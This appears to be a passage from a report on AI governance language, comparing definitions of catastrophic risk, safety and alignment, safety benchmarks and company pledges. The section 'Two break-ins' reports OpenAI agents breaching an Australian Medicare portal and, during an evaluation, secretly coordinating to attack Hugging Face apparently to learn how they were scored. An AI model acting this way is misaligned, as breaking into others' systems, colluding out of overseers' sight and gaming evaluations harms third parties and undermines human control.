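OpenAI and Anthropic deal with the mismatch by keeping separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California and the European Union, uses the statutory figures and warns that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". Its summary of the statutory threshold is slightly off because it mentions more than 50 fatalities but omits serious injuries, which California also counts. Anthropic likewise leaves statutory definitions to a compliance document, to keep its main policy focused on the risks it considers most important. The GovAI commentary calls the separation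 unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep one framework. A company may have good reasons to worry about risks the law doesn't mention, but readers now have to check which document they are reading to know what "catastrophic risk" means.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold. All the harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

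- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Oddly, the requirement about human oversight means that the act's definition covers a model shutting down a city's hospitals on its own, but not a criminal directing the same attack step by step with the model's help, unless the model also did something else on the list.

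The act also excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

The threshold for casualties fell as legislators worked on the bills. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 dead or seriously injured. A New York State Senate bill used a similar figure, 100 or more, but called the result "critical harm". The 2026 version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's term and definition, and specifies that a fall in share value doesn't count as damage.

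California's definition of "catastrophic risk" may stay unchanged longer than the rest of the act. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. This requirement doesn't cover "catastrophic risk". If the legislature doesn't change that definition, inflation will gradually lower its $1 billion threshold in real terms.

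The European Union uses the term "systemic risk". Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Maldonado summarises it, names four such risks: CBRN incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

| Text | Threshold | Causes covered | Causes left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves AI | Persuasion; nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replication are only under study |
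| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident, among other severe harms | CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Anything outside those four |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | Existential threats or global destabilisation; no figure | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | No separate threshold for cyberattacks, manipulation or nuclear weapons |
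| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | "Severe" or "significant" harm; no figure in its capability levels | CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | Other risks, which Google handles under its AI Principles |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Help with CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evading control | Harm spread over many incidents, publicly available information, lawful federal activity |
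| EU code of practice | No fixed figure | CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data are not among the four |

### Risks that dropped out

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, the first item on the list that Madry gave the Senate, from the Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new version as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead deal with these problems through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and by watching for violations.

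The reason is coherent. If a chatbot slightly shifts the views of a million voters over several months, nobody can point to the moment of disaster, and the damage is hard to express in dollars. But the move also changed when OpenAI addresses persuasion. OpenAI measures the abilities it tracks before it releases a model, and a bad result can delay the release. It enforces its terms of service mostly after people have begun to use the model.

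Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework, covering models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. It called this threshold exploratory. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also includes harmful manipulation, which is one of the four risks in the EU code. However, OpenAI sets levels of danger only for the other three, and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI seems to have brought the category back because of the European rules, without changing its view of the risk.

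OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the categories it tracks to those it only researches, even though it had suggested in its own analysis that nuclear risks were likely to be "of substantially greater severity". It explained that researchers can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that anyone building a bomb would still need fissile material and special equipment. Similarly, Anthropic added a threshold for CBRN weapons in March 2025, but the equivalent thresholds in version 3.0 cover only chemical and biological weapons.

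OpenAI's explanation is reasonable, since a company shouldn't pretend to measure what it can't. But it is uncomfortable that, by this reasoning, a company can drop a danger from its main list because it is hard to test, however bad it would be. OpenAI likewise moved self-replication to the research list because its account of how the harm would occur was "not yet sufficiently mature".

### Too small a word, or too large

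Some people in the AI safety movement think the term "catastrophic risk" makes extinction sound like an insurable accident. Insurers pay for billion-dollar losses after hurricanes, but nobody could pay compensation for the end of the human race. These critics argue that once a danger has a price, a company can weigh it against the benefits of a new model. They also object that talk of managing catastrophic risk assumes people can manage it, which is in dispute.

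The usual reply is that a threshold people can test is worth more than an alarming word. The 2023 statement called the risk of extinction a global priority, but no regulator could have fined a signatory for failing to treat it as one. An official can check whether an event caused more than 50 casualties. California and New York also bar frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a court couldn't apply that rule without a definition of the term. The low threshold still covers extinction, for example if an AI system escaped its developer's control and killed everyone.

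This reply has limits, however, because the statutes are about risk, and casualties are simple to count only after they have happened. Before a release, somebody has to judge whether harm on that scale is "foreseeable and material", and that can be nearly as contentious for 51 people as for eight billion. The definition also doesn't distinguish a plant explosion from the end of civilisation, so a developer could describe both in the same terms. The critics' strongest example is the gradual loss of control described earlier, because it may never produce the single incident that the statutes require.

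People who study discrimination, labour and surveillance have the opposite complaint. They think the word "catastrophic" sets the bar too high and leaves present harms for others to deal with. The law firm Goodwin describes the priorities of SB 53 in much the same way, but doesn't criticise them. Its *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) says the law concentrates on catastrophe "rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". A hiring program that turns away 100,000 qualified people because of their race falls well outside the law's definition. So would a chatbot that contributed to 60 deaths in a year, if each death involved a separate conversation.

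Maldonado answers that other laws cover other harms. Colorado has a statute on automated decisions, California has rules on them, and Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act. These laws govern how people use a system, whereas frontier laws govern how a company builds one. Maldonado thinks that the two kinds of law should refer to each other where appropriate, but that merging them would turn the frontier category into a catch-all.

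This is a good answer for discrimination. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race should be liable whether the software took 10^26 operations to train or ran on a spreadsheet. The answer is weaker for surveillance, partly because SB 53 exempts lawful federal activity, and weaker still for labour. No state rule on automated decisions would have helped the Kenyan workers who sorted violent text for OpenAI. Even where another law exists, legislators and journalists have limited attention.

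The people who make these two complaints often dislike each other's priorities. But the requirement of a single incident is a problem for both groups, because it excludes the gradual loss of human control as well as injustice that builds up over many decisions.

### Two break-ins

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how the definitions work in practice. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government learned of the breach only in September. In July OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another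 had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Neither incident is known to have hurt anyone or caused damage close to $1 billion, so neither was a catastrophe under California's SB 53. Both fall much further short of OpenAI's "severe harm" and Anthropic's "existential threats". Neither would qualify under New York's RAISE Act either, but that act takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

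In both cases, though, an AI system seems to have carried out a cyberattack without a person directing it, and at Hugging Face the agents also got around their developer's restrictions. Both incidents resemble causes on California's list and fit the EU code's headings of cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU code sets no minimum number of casualties, so a regulator could treat either incident as evidence of a systemic risk, but would have to judge whether the harm was large enough to be systemic.

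Google's framework might have flagged the Hugging Face attack most directly. One of its new warning levels covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness to get around basic oversight, so that Google can't rule out their "significantly undermining human control". Agents that coordinate when they are supposed to be isolated look much like such models. The Medicare breach is harder to classify, because an agent can break into someone else's portal without hiding anything from its developer.

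SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Losing control of a model counts as one only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, so neither break-in would qualify on that ground. But a model's deception of its developer can count without any injury, if the model uses it to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking, so this exception probably wouldn't apply to the Hugging Face attack. On the facts METR reported, there is a fair case that the attack counts, depending on whether secret communication amounts to deceiving OpenAI. The case for the Medicare breach is much weaker.

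The company frameworks are designed to respond to a model's abilities before anyone gets hurt, so it would be unfair to conclude that they ignored these events. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework as its Astra model approached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first of the company's models to reach that level, a finding OpenAI could make without waiting for thousands of casualties.

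Still, a definition based on the size of the damage gives little weight to a near miss. Australia's prime minister said the direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor and called the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgements are sensible, but a count of deaths and dollars reflects only the minor effects.

### The four questions

The phrase "catastrophic risk" predates its use by AI companies. Insurers and disaster planners had long talked about catastrophes, and Nick Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. In 2023 METR and Anthropic made the phrase part of their policies, which committed a developer to pause if a model posed such a risk without adequate safeguards.

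The term "catastrophic risk" now commits a company to different things in different documents. A company can set whatever threshold it likes in its own framework, and OpenAI's dollar threshold is at least a hundred times higher than California's. In its legal filings, a company has to use the state's definition, which it can't change and which covers much smaller disasters than the AI safety movement had in mind in 2023.

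Critics who worry about extinction can still object in their own words, since "extinction" and "existential risk" remain in ordinary use and Anthropic's policy still refers to existential threats. They can also use the lower legal threshold to press a company about dangers well short of extinction. The term is much less useful to critics concerned about biased software or surveillance. If they call a discriminatory system a catastrophe, a company can now answer that it doesn't meet the legal definition.

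## "Safety" and "alignment" in what companies publish

California's law sets a casualty threshold for a catastrophe, but companies use "safety" and "alignment" more loosely, for many things. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed both a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which might matter to someone who fears runaway AI, and a report on new protections for teenagers, which might matter more to a parent. On the same page, OpenAI described a new product as "advancing the frontier of aligned cybersecurity agents".

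### Seventy-five company documents

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examined how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use the word "safety" on their websites. They chose the companies by chatbot market share but left out Microsoft because its documents mostly addressed other businesses. They used Google to search each company's site for seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They took the top 25 results for each company, excluding duplicates, marketing and anything written by outsiders, and finished collecting by July 2025. The 75 documents included 38 updates (such as blog posts about a new policy or committee), 9 help and research documents, and 28 "perspectives", which argue for a view.

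Their method, critical discourse analysis, is a close reading of how wording gives some people authority and leaves others out. One author drafted codes, or labels for passages, from a random subset of the documents and revised them with a second author. The two then separately coded five more documents per company and revised the codes again. They repeated this step before the first author coded all the documents. Some codes described a passage's topic, such as "Developer Responsibility", and others its way of arguing, such as "Cautious Innovation".

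In these documents, nearly everyone is responsible for safety. Google asks governments and civil society for specific guidance and treats companies as the first defense against bad actors. It warns users not to trust the software too much and sets rules for them in a prohibited-use policy. De and colleagues distinguish this responsibility from accountability, the duty to explain and justify harm that has happened. They found that the companies left it unclear who would face consequences. Their search terms included both accountability and responsibility, which makes this finding more telling and the amount they found about responsibility less surprising.

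The companies welcome a particular kind of regulation. Anthropic urged governments to act promptly and wanted the rules to be "as surgical as possible". Google advised caution about new liability laws and thought that self-regulation and co-regulation worked best in the vast majority of cases. It conceded that some uses of AI could transform society so much that leaving the standards to companies "would be undemocratic". De and colleagues interpret this concession as a way for Google to keep its authority over everything else. That may be right, but on this reading it is hard to see what Google could have written that would count in its favour. Anthropic's stated reason for wanting surgical rules was that burdensome or illogical ones would discredit the cause of preventing catastrophe. Both a lobbyist who wanted weak rules and a sincere campaigner who feared a backlash might give this reason.

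The companies also describe safety as a process they can't finish before release. OpenAI wrote that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned" before releasing it, but that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". So it releases models gradually and learns from how people use them. Google and Anthropic describe similar cycles of testing, monitoring and revision.

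This is a fair description of software and much other engineering. But Anthropic compares its evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear plants and flight tests for new aircraft, and regulators in those industries can refuse permission before a plant or aircraft enters service. If a company describes safety only as a process, it never has to say what result would make a model unsafe to release. Companies do specify such results in parts of their safety frameworks, so the frameworks are a better guide to their commitments than their blog posts.

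De and colleagues selected documents by their Google ranking, and a much-linked blog post can easily outrank a technical report. The documents also come from different years, including OpenAI's 2018 Charter and its account of GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Because the study doesn't compare earlier texts with later ones, it can't show whether the companies' meaning of "safety" changed. They also began with a broad idea of safety, drawn from feminist scholarship, that covers inclusion, equitable access, transparency and accountability. By that standard, a company that did excellent work on preventing bioweapons but nothing on access would fall short.

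De and colleagues suggest that companies use the language of participation strategically, but public documents can't establish that. The researchers acknowledge that they saw no internal documents and that their readings don't generalise.

The journalist Karen Hao made a related accusation in a 2024 Marketplace interview, *The hidden meanings of the AI industry's favorite words*. She said the public takes "safe" to mean that a system won't violate their privacy or judge them unfairly, whereas *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used the word for preventing AI from going rogue. A company can then announce that it is investing in safety, and people will assume it is taking care of everything. "Rogue" is a strong word for a paper that was largely about engineering mistakes. Hao also said that companies weren't really talking about bias, but De and colleagues found them discussing it. Her point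 about announcements still holds, because a reader who learns that a company has doubled its safety staff doesn't know which harms the new staff will work on.

### What "safety" meant before

Whether the companies have broadened or narrowed the meaning of "safety" depends on what the word meant originally. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from the definition used in safety engineering, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and what counts as acceptable varies by industry and use. Engineers therefore call a system safe for a particular purpose in a particular setting.

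According to the psychologist Nick Haslam, who introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016, a word for harm can creep vertically, to milder cases, or horizontally, to new kinds of cases. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone with less power. People later applied the word to single or unintended acts (vertical creep) and to behavior in offices and on the internet (horizontal creep).

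Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has expanded in discussions of AI. It has expanded vertically, from death, injury and trauma down to loneliness, anxiety and over-dependence on a chatbot, and horizontally, to systemic injustice such as biased hiring software and damage to democracy. They cite Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed), which counted biased outputs and influence on democracy as relevant to safety.

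Their other example of horizontal creep is existential risk. So the AI safety movement itself stretched the word beyond its meaning in safety engineering. A lab that used "safety" only for injuries, property damage and pollution would be close to the engineers' meaning, but campaigners would probably accuse it of stripping the term of its meaning.

Extinction would be the greatest possible harm to human health, so it seems odd at first to call it a new kind of harm. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value. This works well for a gradual handover of control to machines, but less well for an engineered plague. Their evidence is also limited to selected quotations, mostly from 2023 onwards, with no count of how usage changed over time. As they note, they are partly comparing AI safety with safety in general,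 and two fields can use a word differently without either having changed its meaning.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety". On this account, a term for preventing disaster came to cover chatbots that say offensive things, which is the reverse of what happened to the word "safety". The two histories are compatible, but they support different complaints. People who think companies have diluted "AI safety" are relying on the history of the phrase, while safety engineers tired of hearing about superintelligence are relying on the history of the word.

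Fearnley and Habli think the technology itself drove much of the change. A chatbot can manipulate a lonely person in ways that a badly designed power station can't, and people needed a word for that. If they are right, the meaning of "safety" would have widened considerably even without company publicity. They accept that politics also plays a part, and they decline to judge whether the widening is good overall. One benefit they see is pressure on developers to be specific. In nuclear power and transport, an operator often has to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The more harms "safety" might cover, the more clearly developers have to state which ones their safety case covers. The drawbacks include quarrels within the field and a risk that the word will become too broad to be useful.

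### Should "AI safety" be broad or narrow?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the broad meaning. They argue that research should count as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever the kind of harm. They think many researchers would agree if asked, but often behave as though only future catastrophes counted. (Research on power and legitimacy would still mostly fall outside the field, as would work on how AI could help people flourish.)

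They judge a definition of AI safety by whether it explains what the field's typical projects have in common and whether it helps reduce harm. On the first test, they object that limiting the definition to catastrophes draws an arbitrary line, since most technical safety research uses existing models. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. On the second test, they think the narrow definition excludes experts on present harms and lets developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They also reject defining AI safety as a branch of engineering, because that would exclude philosophical work on whether AI systems would seek power. They want labs to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

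Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about typical projects is stronger than their argument about reducing harm. The argument about reducing harm is close to true by definition, because a field that always chose the most effective projects would do the most good, but people disagree about which projects those are. They suspect that work on catastrophe wouldn't be the most effective, whereas many in the AI safety movement are sure that it would. A separate field can also protect research into dangers that haven't harmed anyone yet.

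Another drawback of the broad definition is that companies could use it to describe almost any chatbot improvement as safety work, since almost any improvement prevents some harm to somebody. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry about safetywashing by companies that talk only of future catastrophe. But *Beware safety-washing* gives as one example a company that uses "safety" to mean that its chatbot isn't rude or biased, which is a meaning Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept.

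### How "alignment" came to mean following instructions

"Alignment" has a shorter history in AI, and the change in its meaning is easier to follow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, called for early research into "aligning future AI systems with our interests". In a passage that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, the institute said that a system whose assigned objective didn't fully capture what people want would probably have incentives that conflict catastrophically with theirs. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, expressed the same fear in 2020, writing that if machines much more intelligent than humans didn't want to obey humans, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

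Nobody had a superhuman system to experiment on, so researchers worked with the models they had. One of their main methods was to have people compare a model's outputs and then train the model to produce the kind they preferred. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues published an influential version of this method in 2017. In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained this way, under the title "Aligning language models to follow instructions". Some of the researchers hoped the method would one day help with superhuman systems. Customers also liked a model that did what they asked, so companies could now describe a product as "aligned".

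In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and called the subject "superalignment". The prefix suggests that plain "alignment" already meant something more modest.

The companies' critics within the movement noticed the change too. In 2023 Oliver Habryka worried that "responsible scaling" would lose its meaning, and he cited "alignment" as a precedent. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues defined alignment as how well AI systems follow their operators' goals. They also described, without endorsing, an argument that the field had ended up with "business alignment" after researchers reduced human values to preferences, and then reduced preferences to what people want from code completion, summaries and copy-editing.

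OpenAI has also used "alignment" to mean how well its models follow the Model Spec, a public document in which the company describes how they should behave, and which it can revise. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from early 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system of the previous May. It credited most of the improvement to "enhanced alignment" but thought policy updates might explain some of it.

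OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command that covers the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. This is reasonable, because a powerful system that acted on its own idea of what is good for humanity is close to what the early writers on alignment feared. But if alignment means obedience within limits, an aligned model is only as good for humanity as those limits and the people who give the instructions.

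On 29 October 2026 OpenAI moved some way back towards the older meaning. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models must go "beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand human intentions and values, so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new Spec is built on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI described this as part of its work on "value alignment". As with "superalignment", OpenAI needed a longer term for something nearer to the original idea.

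The new Model Spec keeps the chain of command, in which OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both. OpenAI admitted that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news story based on a Reuters report. OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules and now refers to the model as GPT instead of "the assistant" (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

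Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar". One of the main complaints was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz had objected to an earlier version's implicit assumption that AI systems are only tools. A tool may only need to follow instructions faithfully, but the early writers on alignment were worried about machines that would be more than tools.

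### Do safety tests measure safety?

One objection to the idea of safetywashing was that outsiders can't measure safety as they measure carbon emissions. In 2024, Ren and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, offered a partial answer in a paper titled *Safetywashing*, like Adam Scholl's LessWrong post. They tested whether safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, measure anything beyond a model's general ability.

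A model's capability score is a single number for its general ability, based on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. The scores of 26 chat models on these tests form a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. After the columns are put on a common scale, principal component analysis finds the weighting of the tests, PC₁, that best separates the models. The capability score of model i is the weighted sum of its row, (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This score captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

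They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. With four models, the correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, 80% if they differ only by a swap of two neighbours, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between maths scores in the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure similar skills. They treated anything below 40% as low.

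| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, for research on supervising superhuman AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Alignment with human preferences, by public vote | 62.1% |
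| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A negative figure means that more capable models did worse. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' own summary, reports that around half of the benchmarks they examined correlated highly with general ability. A company can raise its score on such a benchmark by training a bigger model, then announce progress on safety without having done any safety work.

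BBQ, a test of bias, uses ambiguous questions to reveal bias and, for comparison, questions whose answers are clear from the text. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind reported scores on the clear questions as a measure of safety, even though those scores had a 76.8% correlation with general ability.

The results are awkward for the AI safety movement as well as for the companies. The standard tests of alignment, one of the movement's central subjects, mostly measured general ability. So did the tests for "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors. Ren and colleagues describe this subject as popular with effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Most of the bias tests measured something separate from ability, although many people in the movement consider bias outside their field.

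A quality can be important even if its correlation is high. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, which is a real gain in safety. But the high correlation means that the company may owe this gain to a larger model instead of any special effort. A test with a low correlation may still be a bad test. Some tests are misleading for comparing different models but useful for comparing two techniques on the same model. The study used open models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, so its figures may not apply to the agents of 2026.

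*Safetywashing*, presented in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, recommended that designers of new safety tests report how closely scores correlate with general ability. In 2025 Ren and several colleagues released MASK, a test that separates honesty from accuracy. It first establishes what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. When companies choose to report the results, tests like this make it harder for them to present a bigger model as a safer one.

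### The four questions

Engineers and the general public used the word "safety" long before anyone applied it to AI. The movement associated "AI safety" with catastrophe, and researchers who went on to run companies helped give it the milder sense of preventing accidents.

In safety engineering, calling a system safe means claiming that its risk of causing named harms in a particular use is acceptably low. A company that calls its model safe in a blog post usually commits itself to much less, mainly to continued testing and improvement. Critics can still say that a product isn't safe and be understood, and the parent of a teenager who came to harm doesn't need a theory of AI to say it. But a company can answer a complaint about one kind of harm by describing its work on another, because the word "safety" covers both.

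The early sense of "alignment" came from the movement, so the word is a clearer case of companies taking up the movement's language. Calling a superhuman system aligned in that sense would have meant claiming to have solved a problem that nobody had solved. Today the word can mean that a model follows instructions or its developer's own specification. Researchers who shared the movement's concerns did much to narrow the meaning. The narrower claim commits a company to less, but outsiders can at least test it.

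Of the words companies share with the movement, "alignment" has come closest to the fate of the queer arguments in Vermont. Critics can still call a model "misaligned" and expect specialists to understand them, partly because companies use that word about their own models. They have a harder time objecting when a company calls a product "aligned". A critic who means the original problem has to add a prefix, as OpenAI did with "superalignment", or a sentence of explanation.

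## Whether companies did what they pledged

A company can call its model safe or aligned without acting on those words, so it helps to look at what the company does afterwards. AI companies have made several joint pledges to governments, and outsiders have checked the companies' conduct against two of the broadest, made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

### What the companies promised

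In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

1. attack their own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), with help from outside experts;
2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
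3. protect unreleased model weights from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. help people recognise AI-made audio and images, for example with watermarks;
6. publish what their models can do, can't do and shouldn't do;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. use AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

The commitments took effect "immediately" (Digital Watch, *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, 2023). But the first version covered only models more powerful than any yet released (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025), so it applied to none of the products that the first seven companies had on the market when they signed. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than a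 company's own current best.

The Seoul pledge was easier to check. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in Paris, according to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Nine of the sixteen had already signed at the White House. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia signed later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows additions to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

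Each company had to explain in its framework how it would assess risks, which risks it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if it couldn't reduce them. The signatories also reaffirmed the White House promises almost item by item. They could change their approach later, provided they publicly explained why.

### Who kept score

Anyone can check whether a company has a safety framework, and a careful reader can check what is in it, but telling whether the company follows it usually takes inside knowledge. Most people who score AI companies don't have that knowledge, so they mostly score companies on their documents.

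Wang and colleagues, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, broke the White House text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in the companies' own publications. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed about three-quarters of the time. They settled the rest by talking with their co-authors.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original signatories of the Seoul commitments just after the deadline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the text of the twelve frameworks that companies had published, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The work was done at SaferAI, a non-profit that had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Co-author Siméon Campos was an early critic of responsible scaling policies, so companies could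 reasonably object that a critic helped set the criteria.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the widest scope. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects company documents, test results, news reports and answers to its own survey. Seven outside experts then grade the companies.

| Scorer | Companies | What earned marks | Evidence up to | Result |
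|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 White House signatories | Public evidence, from the company itself, of a promised action | December 2024 | Average 53%; OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% |
| The Midas Project | 16 Seoul signatories | A framework with every promised component | February 2025 | Ten fell short; best grade B-, six Fs |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 with a framework | Commitments in the framework's text | 2025 | Median 18%; Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% |
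| Future of Life Institute | 9 leading developers | Documents, some observed conduct, and experts' judgement | June 2026 | Anthropic C+; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F |

Anthropic did well in all four assessments, yet its marks were 80%, B-, 34% and C+. Wang and colleagues gave a point when a company did the minimum that a promise seemed to require. Stelling and colleagues compared companies with industries that have managed deadly risks for decades, a standard they call aspirational. The Future of Life Institute also counts things nobody promised in Seoul, such as limits on military use and support for a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. It gave an F to DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul pledge, so a low grade from the institute doesn't prove that a company broke a promise.

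The index's letter grades can also make small changes look bigger than they are. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the July 2026 edition, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28.

### Companies that published nothing

Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a framework by March 2025, when METR (2025) compared them. METR's previous comparison, in August 2024, covered only three. So the deadline probably at least got companies to write something, though some of the other nine might have published anyway.

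According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts those two as failures, for a total of eight that includes all three Chinese signatories.

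In June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework. European officials may therefore have seen one from Mistral, but the company promised in Seoul to publish it.

### Documents without the promised content

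Meta published a framework but failed The Midas Project's test because it didn't fulfil every part of the pledge. The group found risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including those it graded highest.

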